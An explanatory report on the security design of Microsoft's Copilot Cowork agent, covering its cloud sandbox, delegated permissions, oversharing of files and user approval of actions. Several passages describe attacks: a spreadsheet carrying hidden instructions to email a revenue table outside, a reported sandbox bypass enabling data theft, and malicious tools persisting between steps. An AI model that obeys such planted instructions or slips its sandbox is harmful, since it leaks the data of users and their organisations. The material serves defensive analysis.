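# Security and Data Controls in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork Agent

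## What Copilot Cowork is and what Microsoft said about its security at launch

Copilot Cowork is an AI agent in Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's online file storage. An agent is an AI system that can plan and carry out a series of actions with software tools, as well as answer in text. A user describes a job in ordinary language, and Cowork carries it out using the user's mail, calendar, chats and files. Microsoft announced Cowork on 9 March 2026. Microsoft built it with technology from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and a similar agent called Claude Cowork.

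Microsoft 365 already had Copilot, an assistant with a chat window for answering questions and drafting text. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions*, a chat reply takes seconds to minutes and covers a single step, while a Cowork task involves multiple steps and can run for hours across several applications. This changes the security problem because an agent with access to a mailbox can send a mistaken draft to a customer, whereas a chatbot only produces the draft.

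### One request, from instruction to finished file

*Copilot Cowork*, the launch post by Charles Lamanna, Microsoft's president of business applications and agents, included meeting preparation among its four worked examples. An account manager with a customer meeting on Thursday could open Copilot, switch from Chat to Cowork, and ask for a briefing document, a slide deck and a draft status email to the customer.

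The manager has signed in with a work account, which ties the request to one company's tenant. A tenant is an organisation's separate area in Microsoft's cloud, with its own users, data and settings. In Microsoft's example, which uses two invented companies, Copilot running in Contoso's tenant can't see Fabrikam's data. The sign-in goes through Microsoft Entra ID, which identifies users and decides what they may access. According to Microsoft's *Understand Cowork guardrails and limitations*, a training unit for users, Cowork acts under the manager's own Entra ID sign-in, so it can't reach a file that the manager can't see.

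Cowork breaks the request into steps and starts on them. It needs the recent emails with this customer, the notes from earlier meetings and the latest figures. Copilot retrieves this material through Microsoft Graph, the programming interface that software uses to read and change Microsoft 365 mail, files, chats and calendars. Microsoft limits the results to items the user has permission to open. Cowork also uses Work IQ, which Microsoft's *Explore how Cowork works* describes as an "intelligence layer" connecting data from those sources, so that the agent has the context of the job as well as the individual files.

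Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* (2026), a help page from August, describes what the manager sees during a task. Cowork shows each step in the conversation. When it loads a skill (a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for one type of task), it displays a message such as "Preparing to create Word documents". If the request is unclear, Cowork offers a set of choices, and the manager can pick one, type a different answer or skip the question. The manager can also send a correction while the task is running, pause it or cancel it.

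Cowork runs in Microsoft's cloud in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the code running in it can reach. Because the work happens there, the manager can close the laptop and Cowork will still make the deck.

Some steps change things that other people will see. Cowork can put preparation time in the calendar, and it can both draft and send the status email. Before sending an email, it shows a dialog with a preview and a button named after the action, in this case Send. The manager is supposed to check the recipients and the text, because Microsoft's terms make users responsible for whatever Copilot does on their behalf.

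The finished briefing document and deck appear in an Output folder beside the conversation. The manager can open them in Word and PowerPoint or find them in OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage for individual users. Organisations use Microsoft Purview, a set of products, to classify, protect, audit and retain their data. Purview includes sensitivity labels, which are tags such as "Confidential" on a file or email that can also apply encryption and usage rights. If Cowork draws on several labelled files for an answer, it displays the highest-priority label among them.

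### What Spataro said on 9 March

Microsoft had a commercial reason to talk about security that day. Anthropic had released Claude Cowork for Mac in January and for Windows in February, and investors had begun to worry that such agents would replace ordinary business software. VentureBeat (2026) put the resulting fall in software shares at $285 billion. Microsoft's shares lost nearly 9% in February. Microsoft was now launching a closely related product and had to explain why a business should buy its version.

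Jared Spataro, Microsoft's chief marketing officer for AI at Work, gave the explanation in two interviews, the first with Reuters. In *Microsoft taps Anthropic for Copilot Cowork in push for AI agents*, Soni (2026) reported him as saying that Cowork works "only in a cloud environment" and "only on behalf of the user", so a customer knows exactly what information the agent can access. He called Microsoft "the opposite" of Claude Cowork, which he said worked only locally on the user's device and made most companies "very uncomfortable" for that reason.

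That statement contains two separate promises. One is that Cowork runs in the cloud, which determines where the agent's code executes and where its working files are stored. The other is that it acts on behalf of the user, which determines what information it can open and would do so even if the agent ran on a laptop. Spataro's conclusion about knowing what Cowork can reach depends mostly on the second promise.

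In the other interview, Spataro told Fortune, "We actually don't work locally, and that's a feature, not a bug" (Kahn, 2026, *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic’s AI*). He called Anthropic's product "a fantastic tool" but said it had "limitations" in a corporate setting: it had no access to company data held in the cloud, and it raised security concerns when many employees used it. Kahn also reported that Copilot Cowork used the same "agentic harness" as Claude Cowork, meaning the software that lets the model operate other tools, together with the guardrails around it. The two products therefore shared a model family and much of their software. Spataro's selling point was that Microsoft's version ran inside the customer's Microsoft 365 tenant, under the data protection terms the customer already had.

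In Microsoft's *Powering Frontier Transformation with Copilot and agents* (2026), also from 9 March, Spataro wrote that Cowork's work is observable, that users can review, guide or stop it, and that everything operates within Microsoft's "security, identity, and governance framework". The same post promoted Agent 365, Microsoft's product for listing, governing and securing an organisation's AI agents. Spataro acknowledged to Kahn that "AI agents are as subject to phishing attacks as people are", adding that an agent with an email address gets spam and can reply to it.

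### Claude Cowork in March, and the case for each arrangement

In March 2026, Claude Cowork was a desktop application that let Claude read, edit and create files in folders the user chose. The program that directed the work ran locally, as did the code it executed, but the Claude model ran on remote servers.

Anthropic's own documentation gave Spataro's contrast considerable support. As of late March, *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026) warned business customers that Cowork activity did not appear in Anthropic's audit logs or data exports. Conversation history was stored on each user's computer, where administrators could not centrally manage or export it. An organisation could switch Cowork on for all its members or for none. Owners could monitor usage and tool activity through OpenTelemetry, a standard format for such data, but Anthropic said that this did not replace audit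 logging and advised customers who needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work.

Spataro's complaint about cloud data was weaker, because Claude Cowork could already connect to outside services such as Google Drive, Slack and Salesforce, as VentureBeat noted on launch day. By June Microsoft itself was comparing costs against Claude Cowork with a Microsoft 365 connector. In March, however, Claude Cowork lacked Microsoft's built-in view across a user's mail, meetings, chats and files.

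The main argument for running Cowork in the cloud is central control. Administrators can apply the access rules they have already set in Microsoft 365, and employees don't have to judge which folders are safe to share. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available*, from June, adds that files are not stored locally and that tasks keep running when the laptop is off.

One argument for running an agent locally is that it can work with files that aren't stored in any cloud. Copilot Cowork can't open a document on the user's own drive, which matters to a law firm or research group with specialised desktop software. A local agent also lets the user pick folders one at a time, and it doesn't require the organisation to keep its work in Microsoft 365. Generated code can still be isolated from the rest of the machine. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes a local design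 in which shell commands and any code that Claude writes run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. The main program, which reads and writes the user's files, runs directly on the device, and permission checks in the application confine it to the connected folders.

Health data is the strongest argument against assuming that the cloud is always safer. American law (HIPAA) requires a special contract with suppliers that handle patient records. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* states that the company's contract covers Cowork only after the customer applies a configuration for local sessions that makes cloud sessions unavailable. Customers can also run their own threat-detection software inside the local virtual machine, a feature still in beta, but not in Anthropic's cloud. Both points concern Anthropic's cloud and not Microsoft's,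 but they show that a cloud can take away some of a customer's own means of inspection.

### Where Claude Cowork runs now

The contrast Spataro drew mostly no longer applies, because Anthropic has since moved its product to the cloud. In *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*, dated 7 July 2026, Anthropic wrote that Cowork had until then "lived on your laptop", and it began to offer sessions that continue with no device switched on. Since 6 October, all new tasks on the individual plans (Pro, Max and Ultra) have run on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, these users have no setting to switch back.

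For business customers, an organisation's owner can still turn cloud sessions on or off. They are on by default for Team plans and off by default for Enterprise plans. A cloud session can use files on a user's computer, but only through the desktop app while it is open, and only in folders the user has connected. Anthropic notes that the servers process any local file a cloud session opens, so the file's contents leave the device.

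Microsoft has meanwhile taken some steps towards letting Copilot work on the user's own computer. In June it gave early-access customers a version of Cowork that can browse the web through Edge on the user's computer. At its Ignite conference in November, Microsoft (2026) promoted Copilot on Windows as able to "complete local actions" on a PC. A buyer comparing Claude Cowork and Copilot Cowork in December 2026 is choosing mainly between two companies' clouds and the controls that come with them. Claude Cowork saves cloud sessions and their files to the user's Claude account, while Copilot Cowork keeps its output in Microsoft 365 alongside the company's other documents.

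### From research preview to general release

On 9 March, only a limited set of customers had Copilot Cowork, in what Microsoft called a research preview. The wider test began on 30 March through the Frontier program, Microsoft's early-access programme for unfinished Microsoft 365 AI features. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft accelerates agentic automation with Copilot Cowork for complex workflows* (2026) confirms that date. Microsoft's notice to administrators, *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* (2026), listed the test's conditions, including that the customer enable Anthropic as a subprocessor, a company that processes customer data on Microsoft's behalf.

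The investment firm Capital Group had tried Cowork before that. In Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork* post of 30 March, Barton Warner, the firm's senior vice president of enterprise technology, said the firm could experiment "with confidence" because Cowork operated on its own data and within its "security and risk boundaries". Warner was endorsing the product in Microsoft's own announcement and described no test of those boundaries.

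Cowork became generally available on 16 June. It is off by default, and a company's administrators decide whether to enable it and for whom. Users need a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, and the company also pays for each task. Microsoft reported in June that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, were using Cowork, and in November that nearly 80% were. In both figures, a company running a small trial counts the same as one that has given Cowork to its whole staff.

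Microsoft later opened a preview for personal accounts, which was running by August 2026. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026) still listed it as a preview in September. The launch claims about company policies mostly don't apply to these users, because no employer's administrator sets rules for them.

### The launch claims

For companies, Microsoft's statements of 9 March about the security of Copilot Cowork come down to five claims:

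- Cowork works only in the cloud, never on the user's device.
- It acts only on behalf of the user, with that user's permissions.
- It runs in a protected, sandboxed environment.
- The customer's existing identity, permission and compliance policies apply to it by default.
- Administrators can audit its actions and outputs.

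## The temporary cloud environment where Cowork processes files

By June, three months after the launch, Microsoft had published little about Cowork's sandbox. It told customers that Cowork ran in "a secure, isolated environment" but gave no further detail. Its guidance for administrators from the same month didn't describe the environment.

*What Actually Happens to Your Data Inside Copilot Cowork Runtime* (Buckley, 2026) quoted a newer, more specific version of that guidance in September. (Christian Buckley holds Microsoft's MVP award, which the company gives to outside experts on its products.) Microsoft now states that Cowork does this work in a "temporary, isolated environment" within what it calls the Microsoft 365 service boundary. The agent works on files there only while the task is running, and the environment is gone once the task ends. Users can't view or open the environment.

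The service boundary is the set of Microsoft 365 systems covered by Microsoft's contractual data protection commitments. Because the environment is inside this boundary, those commitments cover Cowork's working copy of a file as well as the original in OneDrive. In this passage, Microsoft discusses only users' access to the environment. It doesn't say whether a customer's administrators or Microsoft's own engineers can look inside.

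### From four workbooks to one

In Buckley's example, a user gives Cowork four Excel workbooks and asks it to add the weekly attachments from the finance mailbox, clean up the sheets, match the rows by customer ID, remove duplicates and calculate revenue over the last twelve months. Cowork must also add details from an account list in SharePoint, Microsoft's storage for shared team files. The user wants one workbook and a summary back. This is ordinary work for Cowork. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) includes a similar example, in which a finance team combines forecasts from several workbooks into a memo for the board.

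Buckley pieced together Microsoft's scattered documents and concluded that the data in such a job sits in three places:

- The task record holds the plan, the calls Cowork makes to its tools, the user's approvals and the chat history.
- The session folder is in the user's OneDrive and has subfolders for input and output.
- The temporary environment is where Cowork processes the files.

The job begins when the user attaches the workbooks. If they are on a laptop, the user has to upload them first. Each file must be smaller than 200 MB. The uploaded copies appear in the session's input folder, while the originals stay on the laptop. The user's request goes into the task record. A user can also pick workbooks already in OneDrive or SharePoint, but Microsoft doesn't explain in its user help whether Cowork copies them into the session folder or only links to them.

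The task record also contains Cowork's plan for the job, which here would include loading the Excel skill. Microsoft saves the user's prompts and Cowork's replies so that the user can go back to them.

To carry out the plan, Cowork needs the mailbox attachments and the account list. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot Cowork Explained with Bas Brekelmans, Software Engineer at Microsoft*, a Microsoft Teams Insider podcast interview from about April 2026, the engineer who started the project said that Cowork mostly uses Microsoft Graph to reach such material. Cowork works on copies in the temporary environment, while the original attachments stay in the mailbox and the original list stays in SharePoint. As of June, Cowork couldn't read encrypted files, even when the user could, so a single encrypted attachment would leave a week missing from the revenue figures.

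The calculation takes place in the temporary environment. Suppose one workbook has a column headed "Cust ID" and another labels the same data "Account no." Cowork has to match these columns before it can join the tables. It also has to determine whether two nearly identical rows are one sale entered twice or two separate sales. It produces a cleaned copy of each sheet, then a joined table, first with duplicates and then without. Going by Microsoft's description, these intermediate tables disappear with the environment unless Cowork saves them elsewhere.

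Using a temporary environment helps confidentiality but makes the result harder to check. If Cowork wrongly deletes forty rows as duplicates, the user can't open the environment to see the original table. The user can ask Cowork to list the deleted rows on a separate sheet of the finished workbook, but those rows then stay in OneDrive with everything else.

Cowork may pause before saving the result, because writing files is one of the actions for which Microsoft requires the user's permission. A waiting agent would occupy a cloud machine that Microsoft pays for, and the user may never answer. Brekelmans told Microsoft Teams Insider that Microsoft therefore shuts the machine down, keeps the approval request on the user's screen and starts a machine again when the user responds. He was describing email approval during the preview, and Microsoft may have changed the details since.

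In Brekelmans's account, a task could outlast the machine it started on, which complicates the promise to remove the environment "when the task finishes". He didn't explain where half-finished tables go in the meantime. Cowork would have to save them outside the environment or rebuild them from the source files.

The finished workbook and the summary go into the output folder in OneDrive, where they remain after the task for as long as the user and the organisation's retention rules allow. Cowork can't delete files in OneDrive, so it won't clear out old session folders.

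Suppose the user then asks for one more column, showing each customer's sales region. Cowork remembers the earlier messages in a conversation, but it may not still have the joined table. Buckley asks whether a follow-up request reuses the earlier work or loads everything again through Graph, and Microsoft's description of the environment doesn't make this clear. If another weekly attachment has arrived in the meantime, loading the sources again could change the totals as well as add the column.

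Some information may also persist between conversations. According to Microsoft's *Application card*, a public description of the product's design and limits, Cowork's memory does not. Brekelmans, however, said that the built-in calendar skill keeps a memory file with notes on the user's preferences, and that he relied on it twice a day. Either Microsoft changed the design or the card refers only to conversation content. Such a file must be stored outside the temporary environment to last until the next use.

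Buckley's three places also don't include the AI model. The model reads text from the files to plan the work and write the code, and it may run on another company's servers, such as Anthropic's. Some of a spreadsheet's contents can therefore leave the isolated environment that holds the file.

### How a user's request reaches a regional server

Microsoft publishes a list of the internet addresses that Cowork needs, so administrators can allow them through company firewalls. The browser first contacts a routing service, which returns the address of the user's regional runtime (the system that runs the task). The browser then exchanges data directly with the runtime.

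These addresses belong to Power Apps, Microsoft's platform for building business applications. If a company doesn't use Power Apps, its firewall may block Cowork. Microsoft advises administrators to allow the whole set of addresses, because it chooses each user's route dynamically and may change it.

The browser keeps a connection open to receive updates, and Microsoft asks companies not to cut it off before 30 minutes. If the connection fails, Cowork keeps working on the four workbooks, and the user sees the progress after reconnecting.

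Buckley takes the routing as evidence that a real regional computing service is behind the chat window. He also cites Microsoft's charges for runtime, which are in addition to those for model use, context retrieval and tool calls. Both facts support him, but neither shows which country the temporary environment is in, which depends on Microsoft's data residency terms.

Cloud hosting also limits what a company's own firewall can do. The firewall can block traffic between an employee's browser and Cowork, but it can't block code in the temporary environment from contacting a server on the internet, because that connection starts in Microsoft's cloud and never crosses the company's network. The company has to rely on Microsoft to block it.

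### What Microsoft has not published

Buckley looked for a document describing the architecture of Cowork's runtime and found none. As of late September, Microsoft had not stated what kind of isolation the runtime uses, or whether Cowork creates a fresh environment for every prompt, for every tool call or once per task.

How long the environment lasts affects whether harmful code can reach files added later. Suppose Cowork runs a malicious script during the revenue job, and an hour later the user adds a payroll file to the same conversation. The script will be gone by then if each prompt gets a fresh environment, but it may still be there if one environment serves the whole conversation. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI security monitoring, warns that letting Cowork run code could allow an attacker to install tools that persist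 between the steps of a conversation.

Outside accounts give only hints about whether a conversation uses one environment or several in succession. *Cowork Arrives in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a blog post by Microsoft partner eGroup, describes each session as running in an isolated environment that Microsoft manages. That description fits either possibility, and it doesn't come from Microsoft itself.

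Anthropic gives more detail about its own product, Claude Cowork. It states that it creates a separate sandbox at the start of each cloud session and destroys it at the end, and that sandboxes share no state with each other or across organisations. This is a supplier's description of its own system, but it gives security teams a specific claim to check, which Microsoft's customers would have to request.

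### Containers and virtual machines

In his answer about waiting for approval, Brekelmans called the environment both a "container" and a "VM" (virtual machine). Engineers often use these words loosely in conversation, but the difference affects how strongly a customer's files are isolated from code running in another customer's job.

Every operating system has a core program called the kernel, which allocates memory and controls which programs may read a file or use the network. A container is a group of programs that the kernel isolates from everything else on the machine. Many containers can run on one machine, normally sharing its kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called the hypervisor isolates it from other virtual machines on the same hardware. Some cloud companies use very small virtual machines, called microVMs, which start quickly and need little memory.

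If a server runs jobs for two companies in ordinary containers, malicious code in the first company's job may be able to use a flaw in the shared kernel to break out and read the second company's files. If each job has its own virtual machine, taking over the kernel gives the attacker control of only the first company's machine. To reach the second, the attacker needs another flaw, in the hypervisor or the simulated hardware. Such flaws do occur, but a hypervisor usually exposes much less to attack than a full kernel does.

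Cowork needs strong separation more than most business software does because it runs code that nobody has reviewed. The model may write a script for a single task, or a user may add a skill that contains scripts. Microsoft doesn't validate user-created skills.

Even if Cowork uses containers, that alone wouldn't show how strong the separation is. Microsoft could run the containers inside a virtual machine reserved for one customer, so code that escaped a container would reach only that customer's other jobs. Brekelmans's use of both words is consistent with this arrangement, but it could equally be loose wording.

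Cowork's environment may resemble the one used for code interpreter, a Copilot feature that writes and runs Python code for calculations and charts. Microsoft runs code interpreter in virtual machines on Azure, its cloud computing platform. Each time the feature runs code, it starts with a fresh machine, which Microsoft deletes after the session. The machines allow no network traffic in or out, and Microsoft limits their running time, memory and disk space.

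It is reasonable to infer that Cowork's environment borrows from this design, but Microsoft hasn't confirmed it and would need to change parts of the design. A Cowork task can last hours and may need to fetch more mail or files partway through. A machine with no network traffic, replaced every time code runs, couldn't do that without another component to carry data in and out.

### What isolation protects, and what it leaves exposed

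Isolation mainly protects the user's own computer. If Cowork writes a faulty command that deletes everything in its working directory, the user loses the working copies, but the four workbooks on the laptop are untouched. Browser tasks are an exception because they run in Edge on the user's device.

Microsoft promises to keep Cowork out of other organisations' tenants, which requires two controls. The sandbox has to stop code in one job from breaking into another, and the sign-in system has to reject any request for another organisation's files. A strong sandbox wouldn't make up for a mistake in the sign-in system.

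Isolation also keeps untested code away from the servers that run Microsoft's own service. If Cowork limits memory and running time as code interpreter does, which is again an inference, those limits would also stop one runaway calculation from slowing down everyone else's work. Removing the environment afterwards leaves fewer copies for someone to steal.

The sandbox doesn't protect data that Cowork is allowed to reach. To calculate the revenue, the agent has to bring real customer records into the environment. Suppose an outsider sends the finance mailbox a spreadsheet with hidden instructions for Cowork to email the revenue table to an outside address. If Cowork obeys, it uses its normal email tool and the user's permissions, so no code has to escape from the sandbox. Some other control has to catch the message, such as the user noticing the address in the approval dialog.

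An ordinary mistake can have a similar result. If a mailbox attachment has a salary column and Cowork copies it into the finished workbook, the user may share the workbook with the sales team without noticing the salaries. PromptArmor therefore judges the risk of Cowork mainly by the data it can access and the actions it can take.

The sandbox itself has also had a serious weakness in its network restrictions, which could have let an attacker extract any data Cowork could access, according to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*. PromptArmor reported the weakness to Microsoft on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated the problem.

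Microsoft received the report eight days after Cowork became generally available and confirmed the repair eight weeks later. During those weeks, customers could do little about the sandbox because they couldn't inspect it and its traffic didn't pass through their firewalls. Removing the sandbox at the end of a task wouldn't have recovered data that had already left. Cloud hosting helped with the repair because Microsoft could change its own service without waiting for every company to install an update.

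Customers had control over how much Cowork could reach. If a sandbox fails while Cowork is working for someone, the attacker gets access to whatever that person's account can open, whether that is one finance mailbox and one SharePoint site or half the company's files. A company that relies on isolation alone leaves the size of that loss dependent on whatever permissions its employees happen to have.

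## Whose permissions Cowork uses, and the problem of overshared files

Cowork uses the permissions of the person who gives it the task, an arrangement known as delegated access. Under delegated access, a program calls Microsoft Graph on behalf of a signed-in user. Microsoft distinguishes this from app-only access, in which the program calls Graph under its own identity and no user has to sign in. A backup program that copies every employee's files overnight would need app-only access, whereas Cowork works for one person at a time.

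### From sign-in to file

A project manager might ask Cowork to draft a budget for a new warehouse. The manager has already signed in through Entra ID, which checks the password and any second proof of identity the company requires. Entra ID then issues a token, a short-lived digital pass that identifies the user and the program acting for that user. When Cowork needs last year's budget, it sends Graph a request that identifies the manager. Graph passes the request to SharePoint, the service that holds the file. SharePoint checks the manager's rights to the file and either returns it or refuses the request. Microsoft's mail system makes an equivalent check for emails.

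The AI model plans the request but has no part in deciding whether to grant access. Microsoft's guidance on agents that customers build themselves explains that language models "interpret intent—they do not enforce policy". A cleverly worded message might cause a model to ignore an instruction not to open the board minutes, but SharePoint grants access based on the manager's rights, which the wording of a prompt can't change.

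Delegated access therefore stops Cowork from reading anything its user can't read. Cowork runs inside Microsoft's service boundary, but Microsoft limits Copilot's access there to the signed-in user's permissions too. The rule that keeps Cowork out of other companies' tenants doesn't cover outsiders to whom a company has given access. Microsoft tells customers to check the permissions they give to people in other organisations, for example through shared channels in Teams.

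Delegated access permits Cowork to do anything the user has the right to do. These rights aren't limited to the task, so while Cowork is drafting the warehouse budget, it can also open the manager's old emails about a colleague's sick leave. A human assistant would probably get access to one folder for the job, whereas Cowork has access to the manager's whole account. Microsoft requires approval for actions such as sending an email, but not for reading one.

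### Where Cowork can do less than its user

Microsoft's application card also lists some limits that apply to Cowork but not to the user. For example, Cowork can't delete files in OneDrive or SharePoint. This prevents accidental file deletions, but Cowork can still edit files, and a bad edit could wipe out the figures in a workbook.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether Cowork can use encrypted files. Microsoft rules them out in both the application card and the FAQ, but its Purview page for Cowork says that AI apps can return encrypted content if the user has the VIEW and EXTRACT usage rights, which allow opening a file and copying content out of it.

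The flat refusal is more likely to be correct, because Microsoft states it on two pages about Cowork itself, while the Purview passage is about "AI apps" in general and looks like text reused for several products. A company should assume that Cowork can't process its encrypted contracts, but it shouldn't rely on encryption to keep Cowork out of a file until a test shows that this works. Withholding EXTRACT is safer under either account, because Microsoft's general rule is that Copilot won't summarise a file that a user may only view, though it can still give the user a link to it.

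### A salary file and an old link

Most company files have no encryption, so what Cowork can find depends on who has permission to open them. Many companies have lost track of these permissions. Security people call the result oversharing, which means that more employees can open a file than its owner intended or remembers.

Suppose that in 2024 an HR officer at a company of 600 people puts every salary into one spreadsheet for the 80 team leaders to check. The officer chooses SharePoint's "People in your organization" link, which works for any employee, and emails it from Outlook to the team leaders by name.

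Cowork still can't find the file for all 600 employees. Microsoft explains that creating such a link doesn't put the file into search results or make it available to Copilot. Each person first has to redeem the link, normally by clicking it. However, Outlook redeems it automatically for individual recipients, up to a limit of 100, so all 80 team leaders gain access, including any who deleted the email unread. By default the link never expires, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *SharePoint Online Clamps Down on Company-Wide Sharing Links* (2026).

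Two years later, one of the 80 has stopped leading a team and is now the project manager responsible for the warehouse budget. The manager asks Cowork to collect whatever the company has on staff costs. Cowork searches widely, finds a spreadsheet of names and annual pay, and uses it in the draft budget. SharePoint has applied its rules correctly, because the manager has permission to open the file. But the draft now contains colleagues' salaries, and if the manager shares it with a project group of twelve, all twelve can read them.

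A narrower link wouldn't have prevented this. The officer could have used a "Specific people" link to limit the file to the 80 team leaders, but Microsoft notes that these links also make a file appear in the named people's search results. The permission was reasonable in 2024, and nobody withdrew it when the team leader changed jobs. *Why businesses need to revisit Microsoft 365 permissions before rolling out Copilot* (Schafer, 2026) describes this as a common pattern, in which access outlasts the business decision behind it.

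Saving the spreadsheet in the wrong folder could have been much worse than sharing the link. SharePoint has a built-in group called "Everyone except external users". If the officer had saved the spreadsheet on a site open to that group, Cowork could have found it for any of the 600 employees, even if they had never opened a sharing link.

### Why an agent makes the problem larger

The project manager already had access to the salary file and could have found it without Cowork by typing "salary" into SharePoint's search box. But most people never run that search, and companies have relied on this more than they realised. Redmond's *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* (2026) says that when Microsoft announced Copilot in 2023, permissions in its customers' tenants were "an unmanaged jungle" and security happened "through obscurity". Redmond adds that the tools for dealing with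 these problems have improved a great deal since.

An agent can turn up an overshared file that nobody was looking for. The manager didn't have to know the file existed or be curious about anyone's pay. One request can set off many searches, and Cowork can go through results that a person would give up on after the first page. It also copies what it finds into new documents and messages, which may reach more people than the original.

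A Fortune article from 3 December 2026, *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), starts with a comedy sketch in which an employee named Brenda asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around losing her job in February. Brenda is fictional, but Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that his company had seen "many cases" of agents revealing material information to employees who shouldn't have had access to it. He said this happens because designers of permission systems assumed enough friction would deter overly curious people, "but agents don't get frustrated or tired".

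Zenity sells products for policing AI agents, and Bargury gave no count of these cases and named no company. The article is about Copilot and agents in general and reports no incident involving Cowork. But its account of the cause is hard to dispute because, as John notes, Microsoft itself calls oversharing one of the most common risks in a Copilot rollout.

### How many companies have held back

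The best-known figure on this comes from a survey of security leaders that CoreView published in July 2026. Two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled a Copilot deployment over fears that it could expose confidential data, according to *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026). CoreView sells software for managing and securing Microsoft 365, so it benefits from such fears.

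Palmer does not say how many respondents there were or how CoreView chose them, so the precision of the figure is unknown. The headline also overstates the role of data exposure. Palmer reports further down that 73% of those who delayed or cancelled cited confidential information surfacing as the reason, which is just under half of all the organisations. The figure also combines delays with cancellations, so it counts a company that waited three months to clean up its files the same as one that gave up on Copilot. Microsoft reported over 30 million paid Copilot licences for the quarter ending in June, so many companies evidently went ahead.

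Syskit, another seller of Microsoft 365 management tools, surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers in the United States and Britain. Of these, 76% said their organisations had deployed or piloted AI tools that use Microsoft 365 data, but only 43% said their organisations had thoroughly reviewed permissions and oversharing before deployment. Schafer, an executive at the IT company DAC Systems, cites the survey in an article that DAC Systems issued. Both surveys rely on respondents' accounts of their own organisations, and neither measured how many files employees could wrongly open. Syskit's survey at least has a known sample, and its result fits Redmond's description of the starting point.

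### Microsoft's remedies for SharePoint

Microsoft offers several tools for finding overshared content or restricting access to it. Most of the tools it describes for administrators work on whole SharePoint sites, and some only hide content from search.

| Tool | Effect | Work left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted SharePoint Search | Limits company-wide search and Copilot to a list of approved sites | Choose the sites, then correct permissions on the rest, because Microsoft intends this as a temporary measure |
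| Restricted Content Discovery | Keeps chosen sites out of Copilot and company-wide search, but people with access can still open the files | Decide which sites to hide |
| Restricted access control | Shuts out everyone outside a named group, even people with an old link or earlier permission | Decide who belongs in the group and keep it up to date |
| Data access governance reports | Identify sites with sensitive or possibly overshared content | Review each site and change its settings |
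| Inactive site policy | Helps manage and reduce the number of disused sites | Set the policy and decide what is worth keeping |

Microsoft describes the two search restrictions for Microsoft 365 Copilot in general, without mentioning Cowork, and it warns elsewhere that feature support can differ in Cowork because its tasks run long. Administrators should therefore test whether a hidden site stays hidden from Cowork. Restricted access control is safer for the salary file because it changes who can open the site, and Cowork can't exceed its user's rights.

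Since March 2026, administrators have also been able to make company-wide links expire after 7 to 730 days. No limit applies unless they set one, and they had to do so by typing commands because Microsoft hadn't added the setting to SharePoint's administration pages. Sources disagree on whether the policy affects existing links. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros reports that it doesn't, but according to a summary of Microsoft's *Set expiration policies for "People in your organization" sharing links* (2026), existing links expire when someone uses them after the rollout. A company worried about an existing link would do better to remove it than to wait for it to expire.

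Microsoft has made oversharing easier to find. At its Ignite conference on 17 November 2026, it announced the general release of SharePoint Admin Agent, an AI assistant for administrators. An administrator can type "Find overshared sites in my tenant" and get a prioritised list to review and act on. Purview also assesses oversharing risks weekly. According to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026), Microsoft plans to add a Purview control that would keep sensitive files out of Cowork's answers even if they have no sensitivity label. Its release is estimated for January 2027.

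These tools can't determine who ought to have access. A report can flag the HR site because 80 people can open a salary spreadsheet, but 80 may be the right number during a pay review and far too many a month later. The central IT team usually doesn't know which. To address this, Microsoft passes some of the work to the people who run each site. According to Microsoft's *What's New in Security & Compliance for SharePoint*, site administrators can apply the access and discovery restrictions themselves and give a justification, while SharePoint administrators oversee them. Someone in HR still has to notice when one of the 80 no longer leads a team.

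## User approval before actions, and control of a running task

Permissions determine what Cowork can open but do little to prevent mistakes in how it uses that access. For example, if an employee is allowed to email every customer, Cowork could email the wrong ones while carrying out that employee's task. Microsoft relies mainly on the employee to catch such mistakes. Its application card calls action approval Cowork's "primary safety mechanism." Before a sensitive action, Cowork pauses, shows the user what it plans to do and waits for an answer.

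### What the user sees

A training coordinator might ask Cowork to move a workshop from 12 to 19 May, email the 30 participants, correct the course schedule and post the new date in Teams. Cowork can look up the workshop and the participants' addresses without asking. It then needs approval to change the calendar, send the email, edit the schedule file and post in Teams.

Cowork previews emails, Teams messages and meetings, but for some other actions it shows only a summary. Users can select "Show parameters" to see the technical details. For an Outlook mail rule, Cowork shows a more detailed card that states exactly what the rule will do. The extra detail is sensible because a rule keeps acting on new mail after the task ends.

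According to the June version of Microsoft's user guide, the coordinator has up to four choices:

- The action button, with a label such as Send, Post or Create, allows the action once.
- "Don't ask again" allows the action and skips the prompt for similar actions in the current conversation.
- "Approve All", for when several requests are waiting, allows all of them at once.
- "Cancel" refuses the action, and Cowork moves on with the rest of the job.

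Cancelling one action can leave a job half done. If the coordinator approves the email and then cancels the calendar change, 30 people will be told the workshop's new date while the calendar still shows the old one.

Cowork marks medium-risk and high-risk requests with a risk level. Neither the guide nor the card explains how Cowork assigns the levels, or whether an email to 30 outsiders gets a higher level than an email to one colleague, so a company can't tell its staff in advance which requests Cowork will mark.

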